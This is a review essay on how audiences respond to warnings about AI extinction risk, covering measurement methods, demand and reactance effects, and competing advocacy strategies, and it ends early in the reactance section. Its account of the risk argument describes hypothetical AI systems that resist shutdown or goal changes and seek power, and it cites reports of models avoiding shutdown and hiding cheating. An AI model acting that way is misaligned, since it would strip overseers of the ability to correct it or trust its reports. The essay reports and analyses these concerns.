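# How people respond to AI risk messages: resistance, ownership and framing

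## What AI risk messages claim and how their effects are measured

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised versions of this concern decades ago, and recent progress in AI has revived it. Researchers, campaigners and some heads of AI companies now warn the public about it. AI can also eliminate jobs, help criminals or produce biased decisions, but messages about those harms contain different claims, and people may respond to them differently.

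Social psychologists and political scientists study how people respond to messages like those about AI risk: whether they believe them, whether pressure to agree puts them off, and whether they give more weight to ideas they worked out themselves. Much of the evidence comes from topics other than AI. Interpreting it requires knowing what the messages claim and what researchers measure when they report that a message worked.

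### The argument

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the argument into four steps. First, some AI systems will become capable enough to threaten humanity. Second, some of these systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. Third, some systems with conflicting goals will seek power to achieve them. Fourth, humanity will end up disempowered, a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

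Modern AI systems can end up with the wrong goals because developers train them rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can instil something other than what the developers intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

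The argument that an AI would seek power does not assume that it craves power. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish, which has nothing like human desires yet plays to win and changes its plan whenever an opponent gets in the way. A far more capable system that pursued a long-term goal with the same persistence would treat a shutdown as an obstacle, since it would achieve nothing while switched off, and would treat an attempt to change its goal the same way. It would also tend to acquire money, computing power and influence, in competition with people, because these help with almost any goal.

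Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In their account, people must also deploy the system somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do harm, a condition the four-step version leaves out. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely these scenarios are. Some call them implausible, while MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon.

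The experimental evidence on loss of control is inconclusive. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation in AI systems and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. Results for most of the properties pointed towards the risk, but they came from artificial settings that may not resemble real use and from systems no newer than mid-2025.

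Researchers who study audiences therefore cannot mark participants against a correct answer. Whether a rise in belief after a message is an improvement depends on the merits of the argument. A listener who stays unconvinced may have weighed the argument and found a step weak.

The public rarely hears all the steps in order. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning. Fourteen chains, from 12 speakers, go from misaligned goals to catastrophe, roughly as above. In 6 others, 4 speakers rely on the intelligence gap, arguing that people cannot control a vastly more intelligent entity because it can predict and exploit them. This shorter argument doesn't explain why the entity would want to exploit people, so a sceptical listener who asks about that has not yet heard the full case.

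AI risk messages vary in form as much as in content. An open letter may be a single sentence with famous signatures and hardly any argument, like the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. A book has room for both an argument and a story. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) explain the theory and then present one possible extinction scenario. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reduces the book to the claim that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. A film presents the danger through characters and a plot. A news report usually ties it to an event or a prominent speaker, and in a conversation the listener can object and get an answer. A study that compares a film with a letter therefore changes the argument, the messenger and the imagery at once.

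### Belief, concern, support and action

Researchers use the word "persuasion" for at least four outcomes, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Belief is a factual judgement about whether the risk is real and how large it is. Surveys often ask for what people in the field call p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The wording can matter a great deal. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a book talk for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to intervene could answer 60% under that assumption and 5% without it. Kestin and Soares accept that the clause may have pushed answers up. They also asked how confident people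 were, which helps distinguish a 30% that is a pure guess from one that is a settled view.

Concern is how much a person worries about the risk, and it doesn't always match their belief about how likely the risk is. Someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely but a century away may worry less than someone who puts the chance at 5%. A related measure is salience, or how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. Many people will call AI risk serious when asked about it in a survey but never mention it unprompted.

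Support for a policy means agreement with a specific measure, such as a licensing rule, a treaty or a pause in development. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is closer to a question about concern than one about policy, because it mentions no specific measure or downsides. A respondent could strongly agree and still oppose a pause because they think a rival country would keep developing AI anyway.

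Action means what people actually do, such as writing to a representative, giving money, or changing their vote or job. These take more effort than ticking a box, and a survey that asks what people intend to do measures their intentions rather than their actions.

### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign participants to different messages by chance, often with a comparison group that sees no message or an unrelated one. This makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior opinion, so if their answers differ by more than luck would explain, the messages caused the difference. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a 2026 experiment on messages about politics rather than AI, is a typical case. In the immigration part, researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a human advocate on video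 for 30 to 60 seconds or chat with an AI system that argued the same side, and measured their policy attitudes immediately afterwards.

That design gives good evidence about cause, but not about whether the change lasts, unless the researchers question participants again later. Participants also had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds. Someone who sees the same video on a phone can scroll past it, so its effect in daily life depends on who watches as well as on how it affects them.

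A pre-post design measures the same people before and after a message. Kestin and Soares used this design at Harvard in March 2026, when Soares gave a talk and Kestin chaired the discussion. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. The interval between surveys was short, so outside news is unlikely to have caused any change. But without a comparison group, the design cannot separate the effect of the argument from the effects of the speaker, the other people in the room or answering the same question twice. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, so the results may not apply to people who would not have attended.

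Researchers can combine the two designs by asking everyone beforehand and then randomising the message. This makes the estimate more precise, though some worry that people will stick to their first answer to stay consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss this worry, and recommended the combined design whenever possible. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments*, a later manuscript, notes that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers. The evidence is reassuring but gives only limited support for a general rule.

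In a forced choice, participants see two or more messages and pick the one they find most convincing. The method is cheap and ranks the messages, but it does not show that any of them changed anyone's mind. If 60% prefer message A to message B, it may be that neither persuaded anyone, or that both put people off and A did so less. People are also guessing when they say what would persuade them, and even more so when they say what would persuade others.

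An opinion poll shows what a population thinks at one moment, if the sample resembles the population. A series of polls with the same wording can show a trend, but not which of the many events between polls contributed to it. Differences between groups are also hard to interpret. Kestin and Soares cite two surveys that used the same sentence about making extinction risk a global priority. In 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The gap might reflect age, education, the year or how each survey recruited respondents.

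### How large is an effect?

Different studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into an effect size. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average.

In a hypothetical experiment, people rate their concern about AI risk on a ten-point scale. The group that read a message averages 5.5, the comparison group averages 5.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 2.5. Dividing the difference between the averages by the standard deviation gives d = 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. If the ratings had varied less, with a standard deviation of 1, the same half-point difference would have given d = 0.5.

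At d = 0.2 the two groups are hard to tell apart. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, the two distributions overlap by 92%, and a randomly chosen reader will be more concerned than a randomly chosen non-reader 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Investigative Interviewing Research* calculates the same measures for d = 0.5 and concludes that the groups are difficult to separate even at that size.

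| | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the two groups | 92% | 80% | 69% |
| Share of the comparison group below the message group's average | 58% | 69% | 79% |
| Chance that a random reader scores above a random non-reader | 56% | 64% | 71% |

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these values arbitrary and points out that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides would matter even at d = 0.1. Small effects can also matter for public opinion. If people in the invented experiment back a new law once their concern passes 6, the same bell curves imply that support would rise from about 34% to 42%, and smaller shifts have decided votes.

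As *Meaningful Associations Redux* explains, the usual significance test takes the number of participants into account and d does not, so a huge sample can make a trivial effect statistically significant. An average also doesn't show how many people changed their answers, or in which direction. The half point could mean that everyone shifted slightly, that one person in ten rose five points, or that two in ten rose five points while one in ten fell five. In the last case, a campaigner would want to know about the people whose scores fell.

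### Demand effects

Participants may work out what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is an obvious worry for AI risk studies, since anyone who reads an essay on extinction and is then asked about it can guess the hypothesis.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested the worry directly. They repeated five published experiments online with more than 12,000 respondents and told a randomly chosen group what the researchers were looking for. On average, this made no difference to the results. Even paying respondents to answer as expected had a detectable effect in only some of the experiments, and none when the data were pooled. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports the same outcome with 2,254 participants. *Hey, participants in survey experiments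 aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, credits a researcher named Sood with another explanation, that perhaps people ignored the hint because they were ignoring most of the survey. In that case, demand effects would be rare online, but real effects would also look smaller than they are.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately pushed participants towards certain answers in 11 standard tasks to see how much experimenter demand could change the results. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they call modest. That looks less modest beside an effect of d = 0.2. In the invented experiment, it is about a third of a point, when the whole difference is half a point. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design normally solves the problem.

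Mummolo and Peterson argue that online experiments should resist demand effects because respondents deal with a screen instead of a researcher, and each sees only one version of the material. This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to a live talk, where the speaker is in the room and the audience answers the same questions before and after. Kestin and Soares kept the answers anonymous, but acknowledge that this reduces social pressure without removing it.

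### Terms for how people respond

Direct advocacy means stating a conclusion openly and giving the audience arguments for it. Most letters and books on AI risk do this.

A message can provoke reactance, the motive to restore a freedom that a person feels is under threat. A reader who feels pushed to agree may disagree to show that the choice is still open. Counterarguing means producing objections to a message while taking it in. Readers can do this without feeling pushed, even when they are calm and interested. Either response can lead to a boomerang effect, in which opinion moves away from what the message recommends, rather than the message simply failing to change it.

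Self-persuasion is attitude change that comes from arguments a person produces rather than receives. For example, a student might write down five reasons why AI might escape human control and grow more worried as she writes. The ownership effect is the tendency to rate an idea higher because it is, or is labeled as, one's own. The two often occur together, but they can also occur separately. The quality of the student's reasons might change her mind regardless of who wrote them. Labeling an idea as hers could also raise her opinion of it, even if she had no new reasons to support it.

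Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect, harm or image stands out. For example, if two newspapers report the same safety test, one with a picture of a red-eyed robot and the other with a photograph of a data centre, their readers may worry about different things.

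## Four views on how to tell people about AI risk

People who want the public to take AI risk seriously disagree about how to raise it. Some want speakers to name the danger plainly, including extinction. Others would rather ask questions and let listeners reach the idea themselves. A third view is that speakers should begin with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs. A fourth is that wording hardly matters, because events and trusted people change minds. Most people hold more than one of these views, and some of the best support for one comes from people who favour another.

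Most proponents of these views argue from experience, such as a dinner with a politician, a series of briefings, or years of talking to engineers. These accounts show what they think audiences are like, but are weaker evidence that they are right, because nobody knows how the same audiences would have responded to a different message.

### Say it outright

Nate Soares published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) a few months before his book with Yudkowsky. He argues that listeners can tell when a speaker is ashamed of a belief, and that they then treat the belief as shameful. Someone who looks at the floor while saying that AI might pose certain challenges signals that the idea is embarrassing. Soares advises speakers to remember that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies share the concern, and to talk about it as a serious and fairly obvious problem.

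He also thinks listeners notice when a proposal is too small for the problem it addresses. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised friends who were drafting it to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters took this as proof that Soares had been wrong, arguing that the bill was already slightly too controversial and a milder one might have survived.

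Soares pointed instead to politicians' comments on AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz complained that it would set the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance complained that it would protect big companies from new competitors. These are objections to regulating an ordinary young industry, and neither man was responding to a claim that everyone might die. Soares doesn't blame them, because people who believed that claim would ask for more than an annual report. He thinks the mismatch between the claim and the request looks "fishy" to outsiders.

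He admits that the bill's failure fits both readings. When a commenter asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. So the dispute was partly about the bill's purpose.

Soares's other evidence is the response to the book, whose title states its conclusion. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they could reach through a distant personal connection also responded well. Most famous people they emailed without an introduction didn't answer, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Soares reports these failures himself, which makes his account more credible. But there was no hedged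 edition to compare the book with, and people may have praised it because they already agreed with it. The drafter of SB 1047 was impressed by the endorsements but noted that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

The post describes a dinner with an elected official. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they had a much bigger worry, which was that AI systems might improve themselves until they wiped out humanity, in a process that could start within three years. In a comment under the post, Soares says he suspects many people mistake their own discomfort at saying something radical for evidence that others would react badly.

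Soares uses "courage" to refer to the content of what people say, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash. A speaker can politely tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree. "This is your most likely cause of death" passes Soares's test if the speaker believes it. Saying that everyone can agree terrorists shouldn't get bioweapons fails if the speaker is really afraid of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but is fine if the speaker's main worry is bioweapons. One commenter who rejects the book's title claim still endorsed the advice, because a person can say without embarrassment that the risk is real and deserves more attention. Another, who puts the risk nearer 25%, said he could not honestly announce that AI development should simply stop, because he thinks some ways of stopping it might make things worse.

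ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has tried the direct approach on a larger scale. Gabriel Alfour, who came up with its plan, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most of the public and most policymakers have never heard of the extinction risk. He thinks other policy groups act as though the main obstacle were persuading people, and so worry about respectability and the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. He wants these groups to mention extinction to every politician they meet, and to think about compromises afterwards.

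Leticia García Martínez leads this work with British parliamentarians. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) that one in three of the lawmakers she met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign statement publicly. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings and the statement had over 100 supporters, according to her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Constituents and colleagues also brought in supporters, so these two numbers don't give the briefings' success rate. Staffers and MPs had wrongly told her early on that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

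The statement is a little less blunt than that makes it sound. Its first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing extinction risk a global priority, but lawmakers who sign don't have to say so in their own name. They do endorse the claims that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful AI. García Martínez fairly treats a signature as an acknowledgement of the extinction concern, though acknowledging that experts are worried takes less nerve than saying you are worried yourself. The campaign shows that lawmakers will sign a statement that mentions extinction. It doesn't show that mentioning extinction helped, because ControlAI didn't offer half of them a softer statement for comparison.

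Another reason ControlAI seeks public signatures is to make the risk common knowledge, so that lawmakers know about it and know that their colleagues do too. García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because each took a personal risk. Support grew steadily to about 40 or 50, and then supporters began to introduce colleagues and the work became easier. The same idea would explain why some members of Congress praise Soares's book in private but won't endorse it in public, which frustrates him.

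A commenter on Alfour's post objected that briefings and signatures don't show that the approach works, and asked for examples of lawmakers who had made AI takeover one of their core issues. There are some signs of this that go well beyond a signature. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records a member of the House of Lords calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, though bills of this kind very rarely become law. The peer thanked ControlAI for help with the speech, and ControlAI drew up the bill, so it is hard to tell how far the concern has spread without ControlAI's help.

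Some campaigners are blunt because of what they are asking for. MIRI (2024) said its communications aim to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent disaster. A campaign for warning labels can succeed with voters who are mildly uneasy, but it is hard to see why anyone would accept a worldwide shutdown without believing something close to what MIRI believes.

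Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, wants a mass movement and thinks ignorance is the obstacle. He cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, while 72% worried about it little or not at all. Wilson infers that people haven't seen the implications. When he talked with friends and family, the common objections were that earlier technology scares came to nothing and that machines have no desires, and he found that a short explanation often helped with both. The survey answers could also come from people who have considered a more intelligent AI and expect it to be useful. Wilson notes that people generally expect more good than harm from AI.

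Some direct campaigners acknowledge that their message is hard to hear. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, concedes in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that the subject is hard to raise, especially for a politician who fears ridicule, and that fear often comes only after long thought. A few people may also respond far too strongly. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after an attack that PauseAI condemned, suggests that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of technical people sounding the alarm too early. That is speculation about one case, but campaigners who count only the people they failed to convince would overlook the risk of such reactions.

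### Let people work it out

If the fear comes from thinking about the problem, a speaker might do better to get people thinking about it and let them draw their own conclusion. Nobody seems to have organised around this view as ControlAI has around plain speaking. It is scattered through forum posts, conversation guides and at least one personal website, often as advice about manners that is based on a theory of persuasion.

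The first part of the theory is that people resist pressure. The Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety* warns that "people shut down when they feel lectured". It recommends asking what the other person thinks about AI and starting from whatever they raise, such as privacy, misinformation or jobs. The center also published the 2023 extinction statement, so it evidently thinks that public letters and conversations call for different methods. Its other guide, *How to discuss AI Risks*, advises against jumping "headfirst" into existential risk, partly because the term is jargon. It suggests "human extinction" as a plainer alternative, which Soares would probably accept.

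Futures Garden's *Reactance and future narratives*, an anonymous note on a personal website, uses reactance theory to argue that people push back when someone presents a future as settled. Its example is the claim that AI will replace most jobs, so workers must adapt or fall behind. It proposes making the audience co-authors. For instance, a Japanese programme called Future Design asks people to play residents of the year 2060 and consider today's decisions from that perspective. The note also says that, as of early 2026, no academic publication had directly applied reactance theory to messages about the future.

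The jobs message, "Adapt or fall behind," presents people as having no choice, whereas "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is conditional, and the people who say it want the audience to choose not to build it. The AI risk message might still feel like pressure to agree, or to give up a technology the listener enjoys, so predicting reactance requires specifying which freedom the message threatens.

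*On presenting the case for AI risk*, a forum post, comes closest to a worked example on AI. Its writer mostly talks to engineers who work with current or near-future AI systems, and starts with failures they know rather than with extinction. These include systems that follow an instruction literally but miss its purpose, cause side effects, or break in unfamiliar conditions. The writer then discusses how hard such systems are to test, and how companies race each other and skimp on safety. Near the end, the writer remarks that more powerful versions of the same systems could fail catastrophically. By then, the writer reports, listeners often "extrapolate to the existential risks on their own".

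The writer sometimes then argues the other side, for instance by mentioning the reply that nobody would be stupid enough to deploy a very powerful system without safeguards. Engineers tend to respond with disbelief and examples of people being that stupid. In the writer's experience, people pushed back mainly when the conversation opened with long-term risks or when they already associated the topic with science fiction or a philosophical movement.

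The writer describes the post as personal anecdote, and two commenters found gaps in it. One asked why these failures wouldn't get fixed along the way, as one would expect in a young field. Answering that requires the argument about misaligned goals, which the gentle opening had postponed. The writer replied that many listeners deal with such objections themselves, and that the rest are easier to talk to once the speaker has some credibility. The other commenter had used the same approach and found that people readily agreed but didn't change what they did unless they were already committed to the cause. The writer reported seeing more interest in safety projects.

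Engineers are also a favourable audience because they have already seen systems go wrong and can use that experience to reach the conclusion about AI risk themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may hear about the same kinds of failures and conclude that the software needs a few more updates.

Other posts mix questions with plain statements. *What do I tell the people who I know* advises showing an interest in what the other person knows, waiting until they ask what you know, and letting them steer after a short explanation. *Simpler explanations of AGI risk* recommends a gentle approach in the hope that it will keep the subject from dividing people as climate change has. Yet its suggested opening, which asks why something smarter than us wouldn't become our overlord, is gentle only in being phrased as a question. *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat*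 (2025) tells readers never to hedge and to say only what the listener actively wants to learn at that moment.

ControlAI's staff also ask questions. When a parliamentarian assured García Martínez that a company's board would stop any unacceptably risky system, the team learned to respond by asking whether boards always work perfectly. A frank statement can also put less pressure on a listener than an evasive one. A commenter on Soares's post noticed that the speakers in his examples of courage mostly say what they think, which leaves the listener free to disagree, while those in his examples of cowardice tend to use phrases such as "we can all agree".

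The other part of the theory is that people hold more firmly to a conclusion they have worked out themselves. The theory's supporters have said much less about this part as it applies to AI. The post about engineers reports that they reached the conclusion, but not whether they still believed it a year later. The evidence that such beliefs last comes from self-persuasion experiments on topics other than AI.

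Planning someone else's discovery is also awkward. The speaker picks the examples, knows where they lead and may add the last step if the listener doesn't. People accept this from teachers, but a listener who realises that a friendly chat was planned to reach a conclusion may mind more and start to wonder what else the speaker was holding back. Saying openly what first worried you about AI, as the Center for AI Safety also advises, avoids most of this problem.

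### Begin with harms people already know

The post about engineers moves from familiar failures to extinction within one conversation. A more ambitious version would discuss only familiar harms, at least in public, in the hope that the resulting laws will also help with catastrophic ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) present this view most fully in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, but focus on how to get the public to demand rules.

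Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters don't care much about an issue, officials and lobbyists decide it, and that in the United States this currently favours faster AI development. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are worried about losing control of AI, a figure that has held steady. But in a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Campaigners therefore need to make AI a higher priority for voters, and Trippenbach and colleagues think talk of extinction won't achieve this, for three psychological reasons.

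The first view is that people avoid thoughts of their own death. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality cause anxiety, and that people manage it by defending their self-esteem and their worldview. By this theory, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention but leads most people to dismiss the message. They add that people in AI safety are unusual because warnings of death moved them to act, so they may misjudge how others respond. This is also a reasonable worry about Soares's evidence, since people who like blunt warnings tend to know others who do.

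Another obstacle is that people underestimate exponential growth. In a well-known story, a ruler agrees to give one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard and double the amount for each square after it. The tenth square requires only 512 grains, but the sixty-fourth requires about nine quintillion. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress could speed up in a similar way, and someone who extends last year's progress in a straight line will expect the danger much later. Trippenbach and colleagues think this tendency makes *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, feel unrealistic to most readers. At most, it explains why people see no urgency, since someone can misjudge the date and still accept that a superintelligent system would be dangerous when it came.

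Finally, people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives. Most people have feared for a job or a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The closest shared reference is a film like *The Terminator*, which makes the danger easy to picture but also easy to dismiss as fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the self-reference effect here, which is the finding that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. That finding is only about memory and doesn't show whether people are also more likely to act on the information, for example by signing a petition.

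Their reasons don't fit all of their own examples equally well. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, although it forcefully reminded viewers of death. They explain that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but then the film changed opinion because viewers had personal reference points, and avoidance of death looks like a weak barrier. They also point to the strong public interest in teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These stories are about death too, but the theory is mainly about the reader's own death.

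Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, calling their use of the psychology "inferential" and saying they have no direct experiments showing that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI risk. In their message test with 1,063 Americans, extinction ranked last, but the ranking cannot show that fear of death was the reason.

Finally, they offer a theory of how action on familiar harms could lead to action on catastrophic ones. People worry about AI's effects on their jobs, their children's friendships or their mental health for separate reasons. Once enough of these groups complain, politicians face what Trippenbach and colleagues call "policy demand" and have a reason to act. They compare this to environmental politics, where air quality, biodiversity and energy security began as separate issues and gradually became one.

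The resulting laws could then cover more than the complaint that prompted them. After a suicide linked to a chatbot, a legislature might require safety tests before release and independent audits, make companies liable for harm, and protect employees who report problems. None of these measures would have to be limited to chatbots or suicide. An auditor with the staff and legal power to examine a product for one danger could also examine it for others, and strengthening an existing regulator is easier than creating a new one.

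Trippenbach and colleagues say this is possible but not likely by default, and they call the environmental comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction. Campaigns might stop at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without creating much capacity. They could also provoke industry into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic. To avoid these outcomes, campaigners would have to keep presenting each harm as a sign that AI needs broader rules.

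Even if this approach succeeds, a test before release would protect the public only from released products. A dangerous system might escape control while the company is still developing it or using it internally. A law would need a specific clause to cover that stage, and voters who wanted safer chatbots would have little reason to notice if a legislature dropped that clause.

Nearly all of Soares's objections apply to this strategy. Supporters motivated by one danger talk about another, which he thinks listeners can sense. The strategy uses up meetings that could have dealt with the main issue, and it may antagonise people who share the larger worry but dislike the smaller rule. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that the familiar harms are real, that nobody needs to pretend to care about them, and that they have published their reasoning. They could also ask what happens if plain speaking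 leaves AI near the bottom of voters' concerns.

### Look to events and trusted speakers

All three approaches assume that the choice of message makes a substantial difference. A commenter on Soares's post doubted this, at least for Washington. In the commenter's view, politicians there are now more open to arguments they would once have dismissed, and this shift is almost entirely due to AI becoming more capable rather than to messages like Soares's.

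Soares replied that his own meetings had gone well as early as summer 2023, and that the dinner with the elected official took place in late 2024, before some of the releases that changed opinions. He also thinks that reports of AI systems avoiding shutdown, or cheating and hiding it, change minds at least as much as gains in capability do. He agrees that events matter, but thinks somebody had to tell members of Congress about those reports, and he gives much of the credit to the people who did so bluntly.

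ControlAI reports a similar mixture. García Martínez names two outside causes of Parliament's growing interest. Sexualised deepfakes led some members to ask whether existing law was adequate, and AI became visible enough in daily life to feel immediate. She expects both influences to grow.

In a more striking example from Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. They rose in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Trippenbach and colleagues use this to argue for emphasizing familiar harms, but it supports the fourth view equally well, because searches rose when the press reported a terrible event, not because a campaigner had found a better way to phrase the issue.

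This view also holds that it matters who makes the claim. García Martínez compares two ways to open a briefing. If she tells a parliamentarian that AI poses an extinction risk, the natural reply is "How so?", and she has to prove it as a policy adviser they have just met. If she says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads signed a statement about extinction, and hands over the list, the parliamentarian starts reading names and may remark that even Bill Gates is on it. Both openings mention extinction. They differ mainly in who makes the claim, though the second also gives the listener something to look at and more time to take it in.

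Citing famous people can raise doubts, because some parliamentarians suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez responds by pointing to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who were willing to give up valuable shares. A warning is harder to explain away when the speaker has given something up to make it. Soares also relies on authority. When someone is dismissive, he suggests asking what they know that the laureates and laboratory heads don't.

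The trusted speaker does not have to be an expert. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s which found that personal contact with community opinion leaders influenced voters more than the mass media did. They also quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that many people "believe what their friends believe". ControlAI gained supporters more easily once it had 40 or 50, which fits this, since parliamentarians were by then hearing about the campaign from colleagues.

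Some AI safety groups already act on the idea. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where online creators who normally make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips sought advice on how to warn people about rogue AI. Their followers already trust them. But the advice was partly about what to say, so the organisers presumably think wording makes some difference.

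Probably nobody holds this view in its pure form. Its two halves, one about speakers and one about events, lead to different plans. Campaigners can recruit speakers at any time, but they can't control when an accident happens. If events matter most, much of their job is to have an explanation and a draft law ready when one does.

### Where they disagree about the facts

The sharpest factual disagreement is about whether people have already heard the warning. Alfour says most haven't, so more people need to be told. Trippenbach and colleagues say the message has been prominent for three years without producing a movement, so repeating it won't help. Both could be partly right if people have seen a headline about extinction but never heard an argument for it. Surveys could test this better by asking people to explain the concern in their own words than by asking whether they are concerned.

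The views also predict different reactions from a stranger who hears without preparation that AI may kill everyone. Soares expects the stranger to listen seriously as long as the speaker isn't embarrassed. Someone who worries about pressure expects the stranger to look for objections, particularly if the speaker seems to demand agreement. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the stranger to pay attention briefly and then dismiss the claim. On the fourth view, the reaction depends mostly on who the speaker is and what has been in the news.

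If the stranger is asked questions instead, researchers need to measure how many people reach the conclusion without being led to it, whether they still hold it months later, and whether they act on it. A method that firmly convinces one listener in twenty could still do worse than a speech that mildly convinces five in twenty.

The case for emphasizing familiar harms depends on whether concern and laws about those harms carry over to larger risks. Someone who becomes worried about AI and jobs might be more willing to listen to a warning about extinction, or might feel that they now know what the AI problem is and lose interest in the rest. A law about chatbots could help to control more dangerous systems even if the voters who demanded it never thought about such systems. An experiment on individuals could test whether concern carries over, but testing whether laws do would require records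 of what legislatures passed and whether regulators went on to use those powers for anything larger.

To test the fourth view, researchers would have to vary the speaker and the wording separately, by having the same scientist and the same unknown person each give both the blunt and the cautious version. The effect of events is harder to test because researchers cannot assign a scandal at random, but they can compare people questioned just before one with people questioned just after.

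Some of the disagreement would remain after all of this. Soares wants people to believe something specific, ControlAI wants lawmakers to say it publicly, and Trippenbach and colleagues want voters to push AI up the agenda, so the same result could be a success for one and a failure for another. They have also mostly dealt with different people. A parliamentarian who agrees to a 45-minute briefing has time to ask questions and a professional reason to listen, and an engineer has seen systems fail, so neither is much like someone who sees a fifteen-second video between two other videos.

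## Does open advocacy provoke resistance?

The Center for AI Safety's advice not to lecture people draws on an idea from psychology. In 1966 Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel they are losing a freedom try to restore it, even if they had little wish to use it. Researchers have since tested this idea mostly with messages about health and climate. Forceful wording annoys people, but it seems to reduce persuasion only slightly, and there is little evidence that it regularly shifts opinion in the opposite direction.

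### How reactance works

*When Visual Communication Backfires* divides the theory into four steps, each leading to the next. The first is a freedom that a person believes they have. According to *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, a 2026 handbook chapter, Brehm assumed that people have a set of behaviours they feel free to choose. When a campaign attacks cars, someone who drives to work every day has much more freedom to lose than someone who has never owned a car.

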